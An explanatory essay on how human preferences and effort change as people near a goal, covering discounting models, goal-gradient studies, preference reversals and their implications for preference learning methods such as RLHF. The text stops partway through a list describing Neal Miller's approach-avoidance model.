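# How human preferences change as people approach their goals, and what this means for value alignment

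## What does it mean for a preference to change near a goal?

Human preferences often shift as a goal comes closer. People work harder for a reward that is almost within reach, abandon plans they made months earlier, and lose interest in some things once they have them. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied these shifts mostly separately. The shifts also matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because developers fit many AI systems to what people say or show they want. This is part of the wider aim of value alignment, which means making an AI system act in accordance with human values.

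Suppose a woman has saved for eight years to buy an old house that has a garden but will need a year of repairs. Three weeks before signing, she instead chooses a small finished flat that she can move into at once. We can't tell from the purchase alone what changed.

### Preferences, goals and discounting

Here, a preference is a person's ranking of options at a given time and in given circumstances. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him, and the more common view now is that a preference is a psychological ranking. On that view, a choice is evidence of a preference, but sometimes poor evidence.

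A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A goal can be a very simple utility function. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, defines a goal as a target state, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else. Discounting means valuing a future reward less than the same reward now. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each step of delay, so a reward R that is t steps away is worth R × δᵗ now, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

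With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 per step, a reward of 100 is worth about 35 when it is ten steps away, 59 at five and 90 at one. Suppose some effort towards the reward has a disutility of 50 today. The reward is worth about 48 at seven steps, which is too little to justify the effort, and about 53 at six, which is enough. The person therefore starts working at six steps, although what they want has not changed. This arithmetic alone could produce part of the goal gradient, the tendency to put in more effort as a goal gets nearer.

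Exponential discounting makes a person more eager as a date approaches, but it never makes the person switch between two options with fixed dates. Suppose the flat is worth 100 on some date, the house is worth 120 one step later, and each step of delay reduces value by 10 percent. Ten steps before the flat's date, they are worth 34.9 and 37.7. On the date itself, they are worth 100 and 108. Both values have roughly tripled, and the house is still 8 percent ahead, as it is at every distance from the date.

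### Distance in time, in work and in probability

"Near a goal" can mean that little time is left, that little work is left, or that success has become likely. These often go together, but not always. A home buyer who has saved the full price might have no work left but still have to wait a year for the seller to move out. A buyer whose loan interview is tomorrow has little time left but may be far from certain of success.

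Shortening any kind of distance to a goal can raise the value of continuing. If a reward is worth 100, without discounting, and each of ten stages takes effort equivalent to 5 units of reward, then the reward minus the remaining effort is 50 at the start and 95 with one stage left. If the stages instead take no effort but each has a 90 percent chance of success, the expected reward is about 35 with ten stages left and 90 with one. These are the same figures that discounting produced, so someone who sees only the rising value cannot tell whether it comes from impatience or risk.

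In real experiments, a student who chooses to be paid today rather than later may look impatient but only be cautious. Halevy (2015) points out in *Time Consistency* that a payment today is certain, while the student may not trust the experimenter to return with a later one.

### Five explanations for one choice

Perhaps only the delay has changed. A home three weeks away counts for more today than one eight years away, so the woman may now cancel a holiday for it when she would not have before. If she discounts exponentially, however, the shorter delay explains her new sacrifices but not her switch to the flat.

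Her circumstances may also differ from the ones she planned for. If her landlord has just given notice, a home she can move into immediately is worth more to her, but it would have been worth just as much eight years ago under the same threat. This is a state-dependent preference, which means that it varies with circumstances, such as hunger or the loss of a lease, while the utility function stays the same.

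She may instead be inconsistent over time, giving extra weight to whatever is immediate, so that a year of builders and dust looks tolerable from far off but intolerable from three weeks away. The philosophy blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* gives an example with money. Someone prefers $100 now to $105 tomorrow, but also prefers $105 in eleven days to $100 in ten. If this taste for immediate money stays the same, the person will take the $100 on the tenth day, reversing the earlier choice. Economists call a switch between the same two options as they come closer in time a preference reversal, and their best-known model of it is hyperbolic discounting.

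She may have learned something. After a dozen viewings, she knows what damp smells like and how long the commute takes. She has always preferred dry homes to damp ones, but her estimate of which kind the old house is has changed. Finally, her utility function itself may have changed, so that she no longer cares about gardens, whatever the circumstances and however far off the move is.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
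|---|---|---|
| Same utility function, shorter delay | She gives up more for either home as the date nears, and ranks the two as before | She switches between the homes |
| State-dependent preference | She goes back to the house when the landlord withdraws the notice | The switch outlasts the emergency |
| Inconsistency over time | She takes the flat for an immediate move, but still picks the house when both moves lie a year ahead | She prefers the flat for distant dates too |
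| Learning | The switch follows the viewings, and similar buyers who get the same facts years earlier switch years earlier | She knew all the facts when she made the plan |
| Changed utility function | The switch persists in the old circumstances, at the old delay and with no new facts | Restoring any of these brings the old choice back |

Whether a change in preference counts as state dependence or as a changed utility function depends partly on how the modeller defines the states. Gershman notes that a modeller can list hunger among the states of the world, even though it seems to belong to the agent. More generally, a modeller can rewrite any model of the kind he describes, in which an agent keeps picking new goals, as one with a single fixed reward function and a longer list of states, which could include "cares about gardens". The useful question is then which circumstances a model includes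 and whether anyone can observe them.

### Why choices alone often cannot decide

Most of the observations in the table are hard to get because the woman buys a home only once. Experimenters can do better by asking many people the same question twice, but their answers still leave much uncertain.

In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had people choose a snack a week ahead, then gave them a surprise chance to change their choice. About 50 percent chose a healthy snack in advance, and about 20 percent did on the day. The Columbia University lecture notes *Time Preferences* argue that mere changes of taste should go in random directions. These changes went mostly one way, so the natural reading is that people's preferences were inconsistent over time.

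That argument has a gap, because a lopsided pattern of switching does not prove inconsistency. In a working paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) reproduced the pattern with hypothetical people who are perfectly consistent. On the day, each person has a 20 percent chance of feeling gorged, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5 units of utility. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Someone who does not yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, because the expected advantage of the unhealthy one, 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5, is negative. Suppose 38 percent of people do not know in advance and the other 62 percent do. In advance, the 38 percent and a fifth of the 62 percent choose the healthy snack, which is about 50 percent of everyone. On the day, only the 20 percent who feel gorged choose it. About 30 percent of people therefore switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody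 switches the other way. The numbers are contrived, and the example does not show that real snackers are consistent.

The published article, *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026), generalises the point. For a wide class of choices, including any choice between two options, the data rule out consistency only when the later ranking contradicts the earlier one every time. In the snack example, the data would rule out consistency only if nobody who planned on the healthy snack still wanted it on the day. Such complete reversals are rare. The working paper also shows how little the data can narrow down estimates of present focus. In its example, people plan to do half of a task in the first of two periods, but do 45 percent on average when the time comes. Economists measure present focus with a number that is 1 for a consistent person and below 1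 for someone who gives the present extra weight. From these data, Strack and Taubinsky obtained values from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what they assumed about how burdensome effort is and about how and when people learn how busy they will be.

Longer records of behaviour do not remove the difficulty. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves that, in a standard model of repeated choice, an analyst can assume any discount factors and still find a utility function that fits the observed choices exactly. The woman could be patient and like flats, or impatient and like houses. To tell which, the analyst needs further assumptions, such as that some circumstance affects her future but not what she enjoys today.

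Better designs can separate the effect of delay from other changes in a person's life. Halevy asked students whether they would wait a week for a slightly larger payment. On the first day, they answered once about a payment that day and once about a payment four weeks later. When the four weeks had passed, they answered again about a payment that day. Comparing the two answers from the first day isolates the effect of delay. Comparing the two answers about immediate payment isolates the effect of whatever else happened in the student's life over the four weeks. Only comparing the two answers about the same dates, given four weeks apart, measures inconsistency. About half of the students who were inconsistent on that measure showed no effect of delay on the first day, so extra weight on the present is a poor explanation for them. A shortage of cash may explain some of them. Of 25 students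 who took every immediate payment of $100 on one of the two days, only 4 gave the same answers on both days.

Strack and Taubinsky recommend estimating how inconsistent people are in settings where they can price their options in something whose value to them doesn't change between the two dates, such as money in the distant future. Asking people directly how patient they are is less reliable. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026), a study of Italians before and after an earthquake, found that stated patience moves with a person's own current income, so a temporary drop in income can look like a lasting change in patience.

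### How AI systems learn what people want

Preference learning means estimating what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. Its most widespread form in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls RLHF the foundational technique of the field and says all the leading laboratories use it. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an AI system's behaviour. They then adjust the system so that its responses score well on the reward model. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative, skips the reward model and trains the system directly on the comparisons.

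Both methods treat the rater as someone who roughly maximises a utility function but sometimes makes mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual rule, which is that the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its utility. For two responses, in the simplest version, the chance that a person prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. If A scores 1 point higher, people choose it about 73 percent of the time, and if the scores are equal, they choose each response half the time. This version assumes that preferences are fixed. Suppose a person firmly prefers A when a goal is far off and just as firmly prefers B when it is near, and the data contain equal numbers of both judgments. Unless the reward model also receives the distance to the goal, the best it can do is score A and B the same, as if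 the person were indifferent.

The assumption enters again after training. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes how developers using RLHF train a reward model, freeze it and use it as the target. The model then does not reflect later changes in the people it describes unless someone collects new ratings. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that aligning a system to such a snapshot risks misrepresenting longer-term commitments. Personal assistants with memory are less rigid because they can keep revising their picture of the user. But Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that an assistant acting on the user's past values may pull the user back towards them.

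The error introduced by this assumption can be measured. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the cases. People changed their answer to the same case about 6 to 20 percent of the time. Models trained on each person's answers had error rates 11 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the other groups. The researchers could not tell from the choices whether a given person had grown tired, thought harder or answered at random. The participants were not approaching a goal, so the study measured ordinary drift over two weeks and may tell us little about how preferences change just before a house purchase.

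How a system should respond to a shift depends on which explanation is right. If only the delay has changed, the system has nothing to relearn. If the preference depends on the person's state, the system needs better information about their circumstances. If the person has learned something, there is reason to trust the later choice. If the person is inconsistent, their two rankings conflict and there is no neutral way to choose between them. Whether shifts near goals make such systems more or less stable is therefore an open question. Stronger effort close to a goal might show more clearly what a person wants, and both person and system might settle once the desire is satisfied. But a system that treats every late switch as a new value could keep changing targets along with the person, and one that ignores late switches could hold the person to a goal they no longer want.

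## Why do people try harder as a goal gets nearer?

Psychologists first described the goal gradient in rats. In 1932, the behaviourist Clark Hull predicted that an animal in a maze would run faster as it approached the food at the end. He then built a straight runway with electrical contacts that timed each six-foot section, and reported in 1934 that rats did speed up towards the food. In 1948, Brown stopped rats on their way to food and found that those closer to it pulled harder. According to Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006), who review this work, most later evidence for the gradient also came from rats.

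Early experiments did not detect a goal gradient in people. Smith (1969) had people pull on an apparatus to smoke a cigarette, and Adams, Hammeke and De Haven (1978) measured how fast people walked towards food or money. Jang, Urminsky and Goswami (2023), in *Impatient to Receive or Impatient to Achieve*, suggest that people's ability to plan and reason may suppress responses of the kind that animals learn by conditioning. Other researchers recorded heart rate or sweating as people neared a goal, but the results were hard to interpret because neither response helps anyone reach the goal.

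### Coffee stamps and song ratings

Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng found the gradient in people by running a loyalty programme at a university café. Customers earned one stamp for each visit when they bought coffee, and ten stamps earned them a free coffee. Hidden serial numbers on the stamps let the researchers work out when each customer had bought coffee. The 949 completed cards they collected recorded nearly 10,000 purchases. The average gap between purchases shrank by 0.7 days, or 20 percent, from the start of the card to the end. Customers took 24.6 days to fill a card, but would have needed 29.4 at their initial pace. The researchers estimated that customers bought about eleven coffees a month instead of nine, paying for two extra coffees to get one free.

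A growing coffee habit could also have shortened the gaps. To check this, Kivetz and colleagues looked at 110 customers who filled a second card. On their first card, these customers waited about 3.2 days between the first two coffees and 2.1 days between the last two. On the second card, the gap went back to 3.1 days and then shrank again, whereas a habit would have kept it near 2.1 days. The researchers also paid 42 customers $20 to carry a card that earned no free coffee. These customers slowed down as the card filled.

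All 949 cards came from people who finished, so the result may not apply to people who don't. The researchers bought back 73 unfinished cards from other customers for $4 each, and those showed no steady acceleration. A statistical model that sorted the finishers into groups put 58 percent in a group that clearly accelerated, 29 percent in a group with a similar but less certain trend, and 13 percent in a group that hardly changed pace.

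The same researchers analysed a website that paid people to rate music. Members earned a $25 Amazon certificate for every 51 songs they rated, which took more than three hours. The 148 members studied rated 14,866 songs. As they neared a certificate, they visited more often, rated more songs per visit and were less likely to stop. Members ended a visit 473 times, including 80 times just after earning a certificate and only once when they were one song short. This part of the analysis included people who never earned a certificate, so it doesn't depend on selecting those who finished.

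Here too, effort fell after the reward. Thirty-four members earned two certificates, taking several visits for each. They rated an average of 24 songs on their last visit for the first certificate and 16 on their first visit for the second. Practice should have made them faster, so it can't explain the drop.

People also seem to think harder near a goal. Devine and Otto gave participants an oddball task, where they had to spot a rare item among common ones, and paid them for completing blocks of trials. According to Devine (2025), participants responded faster, without losing accuracy, when a progress bar showed that a block was nearly over.

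### Impatience for the reward

Discounting is the simplest explanation, since a reward justifies more effort as the delay shrinks. It also explains why customers slow down after the reward, when the next free coffee is weeks away again, and why people whose card earned no reward did not speed up.

Kivetz and colleagues therefore tested a case where the reward seemed closer but wasn't. They gave 108 customers either a ten-stamp card or a twelve-stamp card that already carried two bonus stamps, so both groups had to buy ten coffees. Customers with the ordinary card took 15.6 days on average to fill it, and those with the bonus stamps took 12.7. Neither discounting nor a calculation of costs and benefits predicts this difference, because the remaining work was identical.

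The researchers conclude that people respond to the share of the original distance that remains. If a goal takes r steps and a person has completed n, that share is

d = (r − n) / r.

In the model, d is the share of stamps still needed, and effort rises as d falls. A new ten-stamp card starts with a d of 10/10, or 1, while a twelve-stamp card with two bonus stamps starts at 10/12, or 0.83. Hull had seen something similar in rats, whose gradient on a 20-foot runway looked like a compressed version of the one on a 40-foot runway.

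Much of the argument against discounting depends on this experiment, and its result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also ran two questionnaire experiments in which travellers at a railway station imagined joining a pizza chain's loyalty programme. In the first, all 65 people needed to buy eight pizza meals to earn a free pizza, but those with two bonus stamps expected this to take 11 weeks, while the others expected 16. The bonus stamps did not make people more willing to join, so they do not seem to have made the programme itself more attractive.

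The second questionnaire, given to 118 travellers, tested whether people treated the free stamps as an investment they did not want to waste. The travellers said how bad they would feel if they lost their card. Those who imagined having earned two stamps said they would feel worse than those who imagined getting them free. The free-stamp group expected to feel no worse than people with an empty card. This counts against the investment explanation, though imagined feelings about a lost pizza card are weak evidence about what drives purchases. The travellers' estimates also leave open the possibility that people with bonus stamps become more confident that they will finish soon, and act on that confidence.

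### The goal as a reference point

Heath, Larrick and Wu argued in *Goals as Reference Points* (1999) that a goal divides outcomes into successes and failures. They borrowed the idea from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion), and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity). Being ten units short of a goal therefore feels only slightly worse than being nine short, but being one short feels much worse than reaching it.

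Suppose the pain of falling short equals the square root of the number of steps left. Someone nine steps short feels a pain of 3, and someone eight steps short feels 2.83, so the step from nine to eight relieves only 0.17. The step from two to one relieves 0.41, and the last step relieves 1. If every step takes the same effort, the last is almost six times as worthwhile as the step from nine to eight. This is true even if the person isn't impatient and the goal brings no outside reward.

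People seem to care about narrowly missing a target. *Round Numbers as Goals* reports that professional baseball players adjust their behaviour late in the season to finish with a batting average just above .300, and that high school students are more likely to retake the SAT, an American college entrance test, after scoring just below a round number. In the large field study *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running*, runners' satisfaction with their finishing times showed both loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. Satisfaction also jumped at the runner's own target time, which prospect theory does not predict. This jump gives a runner close to the target even more reason to make a final effort.

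In 2024, Au and Feldman replicated the 1999 research and found strong support for its claim that people are more willing to make an effort for near goals than for distant ones. FORRT's *Goals as Reference Points*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as successful.

The coffee data fit the square-root rule less well. Under that rule, motivation should rise most sharply at the very end, but customers accelerated most at the start and less after that. Among those who filled two cards, the gap between coffees fell from 3.2 to 2.8 days at the start of the first card and only from 2.2 to 2.1 at the end. This might just be because customers could get only one stamp per visit and might not want to go twice a day. But Hull's rats also accelerated less as they neared the food.

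The effect of the bonus stamps is harder to explain with the square-root rule. With ten coffees still to buy, customers with either card should feel the same pain and gain the same relief from each purchase. If distance is measured as a share of the card instead, each purchase covers a tenth of the ordinary card but only a twelfth of the longer one, which makes each step about 9 percent less valuable on the longer card. Customers with the longer card should therefore have bought coffee more slowly, but they bought it faster. A different curve might fit, but this simple version of the pain of falling short cannot explain both the gradient and the effect of the bonus stamps.

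### What else people could be doing

Effort also has an opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever else a person could do with the same time and energy. Emanuel, Katzir and Liberman published an opportunity-cost model of goal gradients in 2022.

Opportunity costs could matter because the return on each remaining hour of work rises as the goal gets nearer. Someone who needs ten more hours to earn a reward worth 100 will earn 10 an hour. With two hours left, the same person will earn 50 an hour. If an alternative worth 15 an hour means giving up the goal, it makes sense to take it with ten hours left but not with two. The person's tastes and the value of the reward haven't changed, but fewer alternatives are good enough to interrupt the work. To an observer, the person would seem easily distracted early on and single-minded near the end.

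This explanation doesn't require people to be impatient, and it applies to goals that take an afternoon as well as goals that take years. Like discounting, it doesn't easily explain the effect of the bonus stamps, because two free stamps change neither the number of coffees left to buy nor what else the customer could do with the money.

### Wanting to be finished

People may also try harder because they want to finish for its own sake, or to know that the reward is secure. Café customers hurried to complete their cards even though they could not claim the free coffee until their next visit. But in most experiments, finishing the task also brings the payment closer, so these motives are hard to separate from wanting to be paid sooner.

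Jang (2024), in *Inconsistencies in Consumer Intertemporal Decisions and Marketplace Inferences*, separated approval of a person's work from payment of the bonus by giving each its own date. In the first experiment, 165 online workers chose between short tasks that they might really have to do. When two tasks paid the same bonus on the same day, 90 percent chose the one with earlier approval. Some accepted a smaller or later bonus to get earlier approval. When approval came on the same day, 13 percent chose a task with a maximum bonus of $0.90 over one with a maximum of $1.00, but 33 percent did when the $0.90 task came with approval a week earlier. Similarly, 15 percent accepted payment two days later when the approval dates were the same, and 52 percent did when the later payment came with earlier approval.

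These workers might have wanted the satisfaction of completing a job, or just the news that they would be paid. Jang's next two experiments involved no work. About 200 people chose between lotteries with prizes of $30 and $40, each with its own draw and payment dates. People disliked waiting for the draw even when the payment date stayed the same, though a delay in the draw mattered only about a third as much as an equal delay in payment. In another hypothetical choice, people preferred to receive a debit card sooner even if they couldn't use the money on it any earlier. That effect was about a tenth as large as the effect of waiting for the money.

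How strongly people want to finish remains uncertain. An earlier conference abstract, also called *Impatient to Receive or Impatient to Achieve*, describes a large effect of reaching the goal sooner and a somewhat smaller effect of receiving the reward sooner. In Jang's lottery and debit card experiments, payment mattered much more. The abstract concerned completing goals, while the lotteries and cards offered only information or reassurance, so people may value finishing a task more than learning about a prize.

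Jang also measured how much the wish for early approval could distort estimates of impatience. Participants imagined a job that paid $500 in two months and said how much they would accept in one month instead. When approval came with each payment, the average answer was about $415, which implies that a month's delay reduces the value of money by 17 percent. When approval came after one month for both options, the average was about $423, which implies a reduction of 15.4 percent. On these figures, roughly a tenth of the apparent impatience for money was a wish for earlier approval.

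Other experiments support the idea that people want to close an open task. In some of the studies in *Can't Wait to Pay*, people accepted less money to get it sooner when that let them complete a goal. *Impatience Over Time* found that people feel more impatient when a wait is almost over, even after accounting for how long they have already waited, and traced this to a desire for closure. People who are only waiting can't try harder, so what increases near the end must be partly a feeling about being nearly done.

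The wish to finish could strengthen the goal gradient in two ways. Finishing is a second reward, which people may also discount when it is far off, and progress makes success look more certain. This added certainty might help explain the effect of the bonus stamps, if they made customers believe they could earn a free coffee.

### When effort does not rise steadily

Motivation can also start high and slump in the middle of a task, as Bonezzi and colleagues reported in 2011. The square-root rule can produce this pattern if people count from the start during the first half and from the end during the second. In a ten-step task, the first step is then worth 1, the fifth 0.24, and the tenth 1 again. The café customers showed no early burst, since their longest gap came at the start of the card. People may count from the start only in some tasks.

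People also have a good reason to keep a steady pace when the reward is certain. Suppose the strain of a day's work equals the square of the amount done. Spreading ten units of work evenly over two days produces a total strain of 25 + 25 = 50. Doing three units on the first day and seven on the second produces 9 + 49 = 58. Someone who is sure of the reward, has a fixed amount to do and cares only about strain should therefore work evenly. Speeding up makes sense only if something else changes along the way, such as the value of the reward, the alternatives or the chance of success.

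The customers with unrewarded cards were guaranteed $20 no matter how much coffee they bought, and they bought it less often as time went on. Seeing the card fill up was evidently not enough to make them speed up.

### Refusing better options near the end

Being close to a goal can also change which option a person chooses. Jang and colleagues cite research by Jhang and Lynch (2015) in which people who had nearly completed a task preferred to continue it rather than switch to one with a higher reward. They also cite evidence that people with several credit card debts tend to pay the balance they are close to clearing, even when this costs them more interest. For example, someone might owe $100 at 12 percent on one card and $2,000 at 24 percent on another. Paying $100 towards the second card would save $24 in interest over a year, twice as much as clearing the first.

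A person with two minutes left on a task may do well to finish it rather than switch to a better-paid one. To find out whether people persist too long, researchers need to compare their choices with the best ones available. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, designed a game that made this possible. Thirty participants filled a net with fish, crabs or octopuses and earned a reward only when it was full. On each turn, they saw how much of each kind they could add. The net could hold only one kind at a time, so anyone who switched had to empty it. The amounts on offer drifted and occasionally jumped or collapsed, so sometimes it was better to throw away a half-full net and start again.

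The researchers compared each decision with a computer model that simulated many possible future offers and picked the kind likely to fill the net fastest. This model predicted people's choices better than simpler rules did, but people switched less readily than the model did, and the gap widened as the net filled up. The model already accounts for a fuller net being a good reason to continue, so the opportunity-cost calculation can't justify the participants' extra reluctance to switch. The evidence that this bias grew with progress is moderate and comes from a small group, but the bias itself was clear and was similar when the researchers retested the same people.

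Attention seems to be part of the reason. Between choices in a second session, participants briefly saw the three symbols and had to say where each had been. They were faster and more accurate with the symbol they were currently collecting, and their accuracy for it improved the longer they had been collecting it. People with a stronger bias toward what they were collecting also persisted more in the main game, with a correlation of 0.50. As the net filled, participants responded less to both a collapse in the current offer and a tempting alternative, and their response to the alternative fell more.

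Holton and colleagues also tested 26 patients with brain damage. Those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain whose activity had tracked progress in the first group, were less committed to their current goal. As a result, they did better at the game. Strong commitment may still be useful elsewhere, for instance when reconsidering a plan takes time or when every alternative is a distraction.

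### How much of this is a change in preference?

Most of the goal gradient can occur without a change in people's values. Café customers bought coffee more often as they neared the tenth stamp on a loyalty card, but nothing in the data suggests that they had come to like coffee more. When they started a new card, they slowed to their old pace, then sped up again in the same way. A lasting change in their utility function would have carried over to the second card. Either the reward became more valuable to them as it drew closer, or they had a preference that depends on progress and resets when progress does.

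How to classify the gradient depends on which explanation is right. If discounting or opportunity costs explain it, the utility function stays the same and only the return on a unit of effort changes. If the goal acts as a reference point, the value of one more step depends on the distance left, so the preference is state-dependent, with progress as the state. A wish to finish can be as stable as any other preference, but an observer who records only money and payment dates may mistake it for impatience. The effect of the bonus stamps shows that the relevant state may be perceived progress, which can differ from the work that remains.

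Over-persistence is closer to a real change in how people rank their options. In the fishing game, people near completion rejected alternatives they might have accepted earlier, even after the model accounted for the fuller net. They may have valued finishing more at that point, which would again be a state-dependent preference. The attention results suggest they may also have failed to weigh the alternatives properly. If so, the refusal was partly a mistake and a poor guide to what they wanted.

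## Why do people sometimes change course when a goal is close?

As a goal gets close, some people cling to it and others drop it. The woman who saved for a house but bought a flat changed her mind three weeks before signing, when she had already done most of the saving and searching. Researchers explain such late changes in several ways. A smaller reward may have become available at once, or fear of the goal may have grown faster than the wish to reach it. The person's attention may also have shifted to practical difficulties or to a different goal. Each explanation predicts a different kind of change, so someone who knows the circumstances can make a reasonable guess about what the person will do.

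### When a smaller reward comes within reach

The usual explanation for giving in to temptation is hyperbolic discounting. Its simplest formula, which the psychologist James Mazur published in 1987, is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the present value of a reward, A is its amount, D is the delay, and k is a number that is higher for more impatient people. With k = 1 per day, a delay of one day halves the value of an immediate reward. If the reward is already ten days away, one more day takes off only about 8 percent.

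Suppose a person with this k can have 50 on a certain day or 100 three days later.

| Days until the smaller reward | Present value of the 50 | Present value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 25 | 20 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 |

While the smaller reward of 50 is more than two days away, the person plans to wait for the 100. At two days, the person values the two rewards equally, and after that prefers the 50. Someone who discounted both rewards exponentially at the same rate would never switch.

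If the smaller reward is S, the larger is L, and the gap between them is g days, the switch comes Sg / (L − S) − 1/k days before the smaller reward. In the example, that is 3 − 1 = 2 days. A more patient person with a k of 0.5 switches one day before. With a k of 0.25 the result is −1, so the person waits for the 100 even when the 50 is available immediately. Under this formula, no one switches more than three days before the smaller reward for these two rewards, however impatient they are.

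Many economists use a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of everything that is not immediate by the same number, β, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, use it to show how people can reverse a choice between two things that arrive at the same time. In their example, β is 0.5 and there is no other discounting. A "virtue", such as fruit, brings 25 units of utility in the period when the person gets it and 200 in the next. A "vice", such as chocolate, brings 100 in each. A person choosing one period ahead picks the fruit, because both periods are in the future, which makes the fruit worth 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5 and the chocolate 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100. When the time comes to eat, the first period is no longer discounted, so the person switches to the chocolate, which is now worth 100 +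 0.5 × 100 = 150, while the fruit is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125.

### Fruit, chocolate and hunger

Read and van Leeuwen looked for this pattern in the snack study described earlier, which they ran with 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Of the 99 people who ordered fruit a week ahead, about 70 took an unhealthy snack on the day. Of the 101 who ordered an unhealthy snack, only about 5 switched to fruit. According to the online chapter *Exponential discounting anomalies*, 25 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women ended up with fruit.

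The researchers also varied how hungry people were by making some visits just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, so a person could be full or hungry when ordering, and full or hungry a week later. People who expected to be hungry a week later ordered fruit about 32 percentage points less often. This state-dependent preference is sensible if chocolate is better at stopping hunger. But people who were hungry while ordering also chose fruit about 20 points less often, although their hunger that day had no bearing on how they would feel a week later. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to an "empathy gap": people find it hard to imagine what they would want in a different bodily state.

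Hunger does not explain the whole switch, because many people switched even though they ordered and ate at the same time of day. Of those who had ordered fruit, 82 percent gave it up if they were hungry both times, and 62 percent did if they were full both times. They should have been able to use their appetite while ordering to predict what they would want, so the immediacy of the snack probably mattered too.

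Strack and Taubinsky's objection still applies, because about 30 people who had ordered fruit did take it. The comparison between equally hungry groups makes it unlikely that hunger was a source of surprise on the day, but it does not rule out other surprises, such as a bad morning or a colleague's birthday cake.

About 30 percent of the people who had ordered fruit later took it, compared with 5 percent of the others. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people partly stick to a plan even when their desires have changed. The difference may also arise because the people who ordered fruit liked it more.

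### Can anyone predict when the switch will come?

Researchers can easily produce preference reversals over money in a laboratory. *Exponential discounting anomalies* describes an experiment by Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) in which 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both came closer. Predicting when a particular person will switch is much harder.

*In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* reports a preregistered test, in which the researchers fixed their predictions and analysis before collecting data. They asked people 160 questions, each offering a choice between some amount now and a hypothetical £820 or £1,000 after a delay of between a week and two years. They used the answers to estimate how steeply each person discounted each amount, then wrote pairs of questions for that person offering £820 or a later £1,000. One question in each pair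 put both rewards in the future. The other made the £820 available at once and kept the same gap between the rewards. The researchers expected people to choose the £1,000 both times in some pairs and the £820 both times in others, and to switch between them in the rest.

The 107 people in the final analysis mostly behaved as expected in the first two kinds of pair. Where the formulas predicted a reversal, however, the great majority chose the £820 both times, showing more impatience than their earlier answers had implied. Reversals may still have existed at shorter delays, since people went from choosing the £1,000 to choosing the £820 somewhere between the delays that the researchers tried. The earlier questions had an average delay of about four months and the tailored ones averaged about four and a half years, so the researchers were extrapolating a long way from the earlier answers.

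The sample favoured the theory, because the researchers had dropped 89 people whose answers did not show a regular decline in value with delay and another 84 who did not discount the smaller sum more steeply. An earlier test gave the theory no more support. Kable and Glimcher (2010) added 60 days to both delays and looked at the choices where the hyperbolic formula predicted a change. Most people did not change their choice, and those who did were as likely to switch in one direction as the other.

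Reversals also do not prove that people discount hyperbolically. People tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and an exponential discounter with a separate rate for each sum can also reverse. Suppose someone values the 50 from the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.7 per day and the 100 with one of 0.78. A day ahead, the 50 is worth 35 and the 100, then four days away, is worth 37. On the day itself, they are worth 50 and 47.5, so the person takes the 50. In the preregistered study, the hyperbolic formula with two rates predicted the tailored choices better for 75 of the 107 people, but an exponential formula with a single rate best fit all the answers together. The evidence that people drift towards immediate rewards is good, especially for food, but the formulas poorly predict the date on which someone will switch.

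Temptation cannot explain some reversals. In *Choice reversal without temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) told students in Bologna that they would have to listen once to 20 minutes of annoying noise, and asked them to rank three dates for it: that day, two weeks later and four weeks later. Under any discounting formula, people who discount the future should put the noise off as long as possible and never change their minds. Only 11 of the 161 students who completed the experiment ranked the dates that way. About two thirds wanted to get the noise over with that day.

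Two weeks later, the 90 students who had not yet heard the noise ranked the two remaining dates again, and 20 (22 percent) reversed their earlier order. About half were inconsistent in some way, including those who preferred hearing the noise today to hearing it in two weeks, but preferred four weeks to two. Casari and Dragone think the students were probably uncertain how unpleasant the noise would be on a given day. The bids fit this explanation, since 44 of 114 students bid for the right to revise their ranking later, and people who worried only about temptation would have had no reason to pay for that right.

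### When fear grows faster than desire

A goal can also frighten the person who wants it. In 1944, the psychologist Neal Miller proposed a model of such conflicts based on experiments with rats. Fenz (1963), in *The Effect of Conflict-Producing Stress on Sensory, Perceptual and Cognitive Functioning*, sets out its four assumptions:

- The tendency to approach a goal gets stronger as the goal gets nearer.
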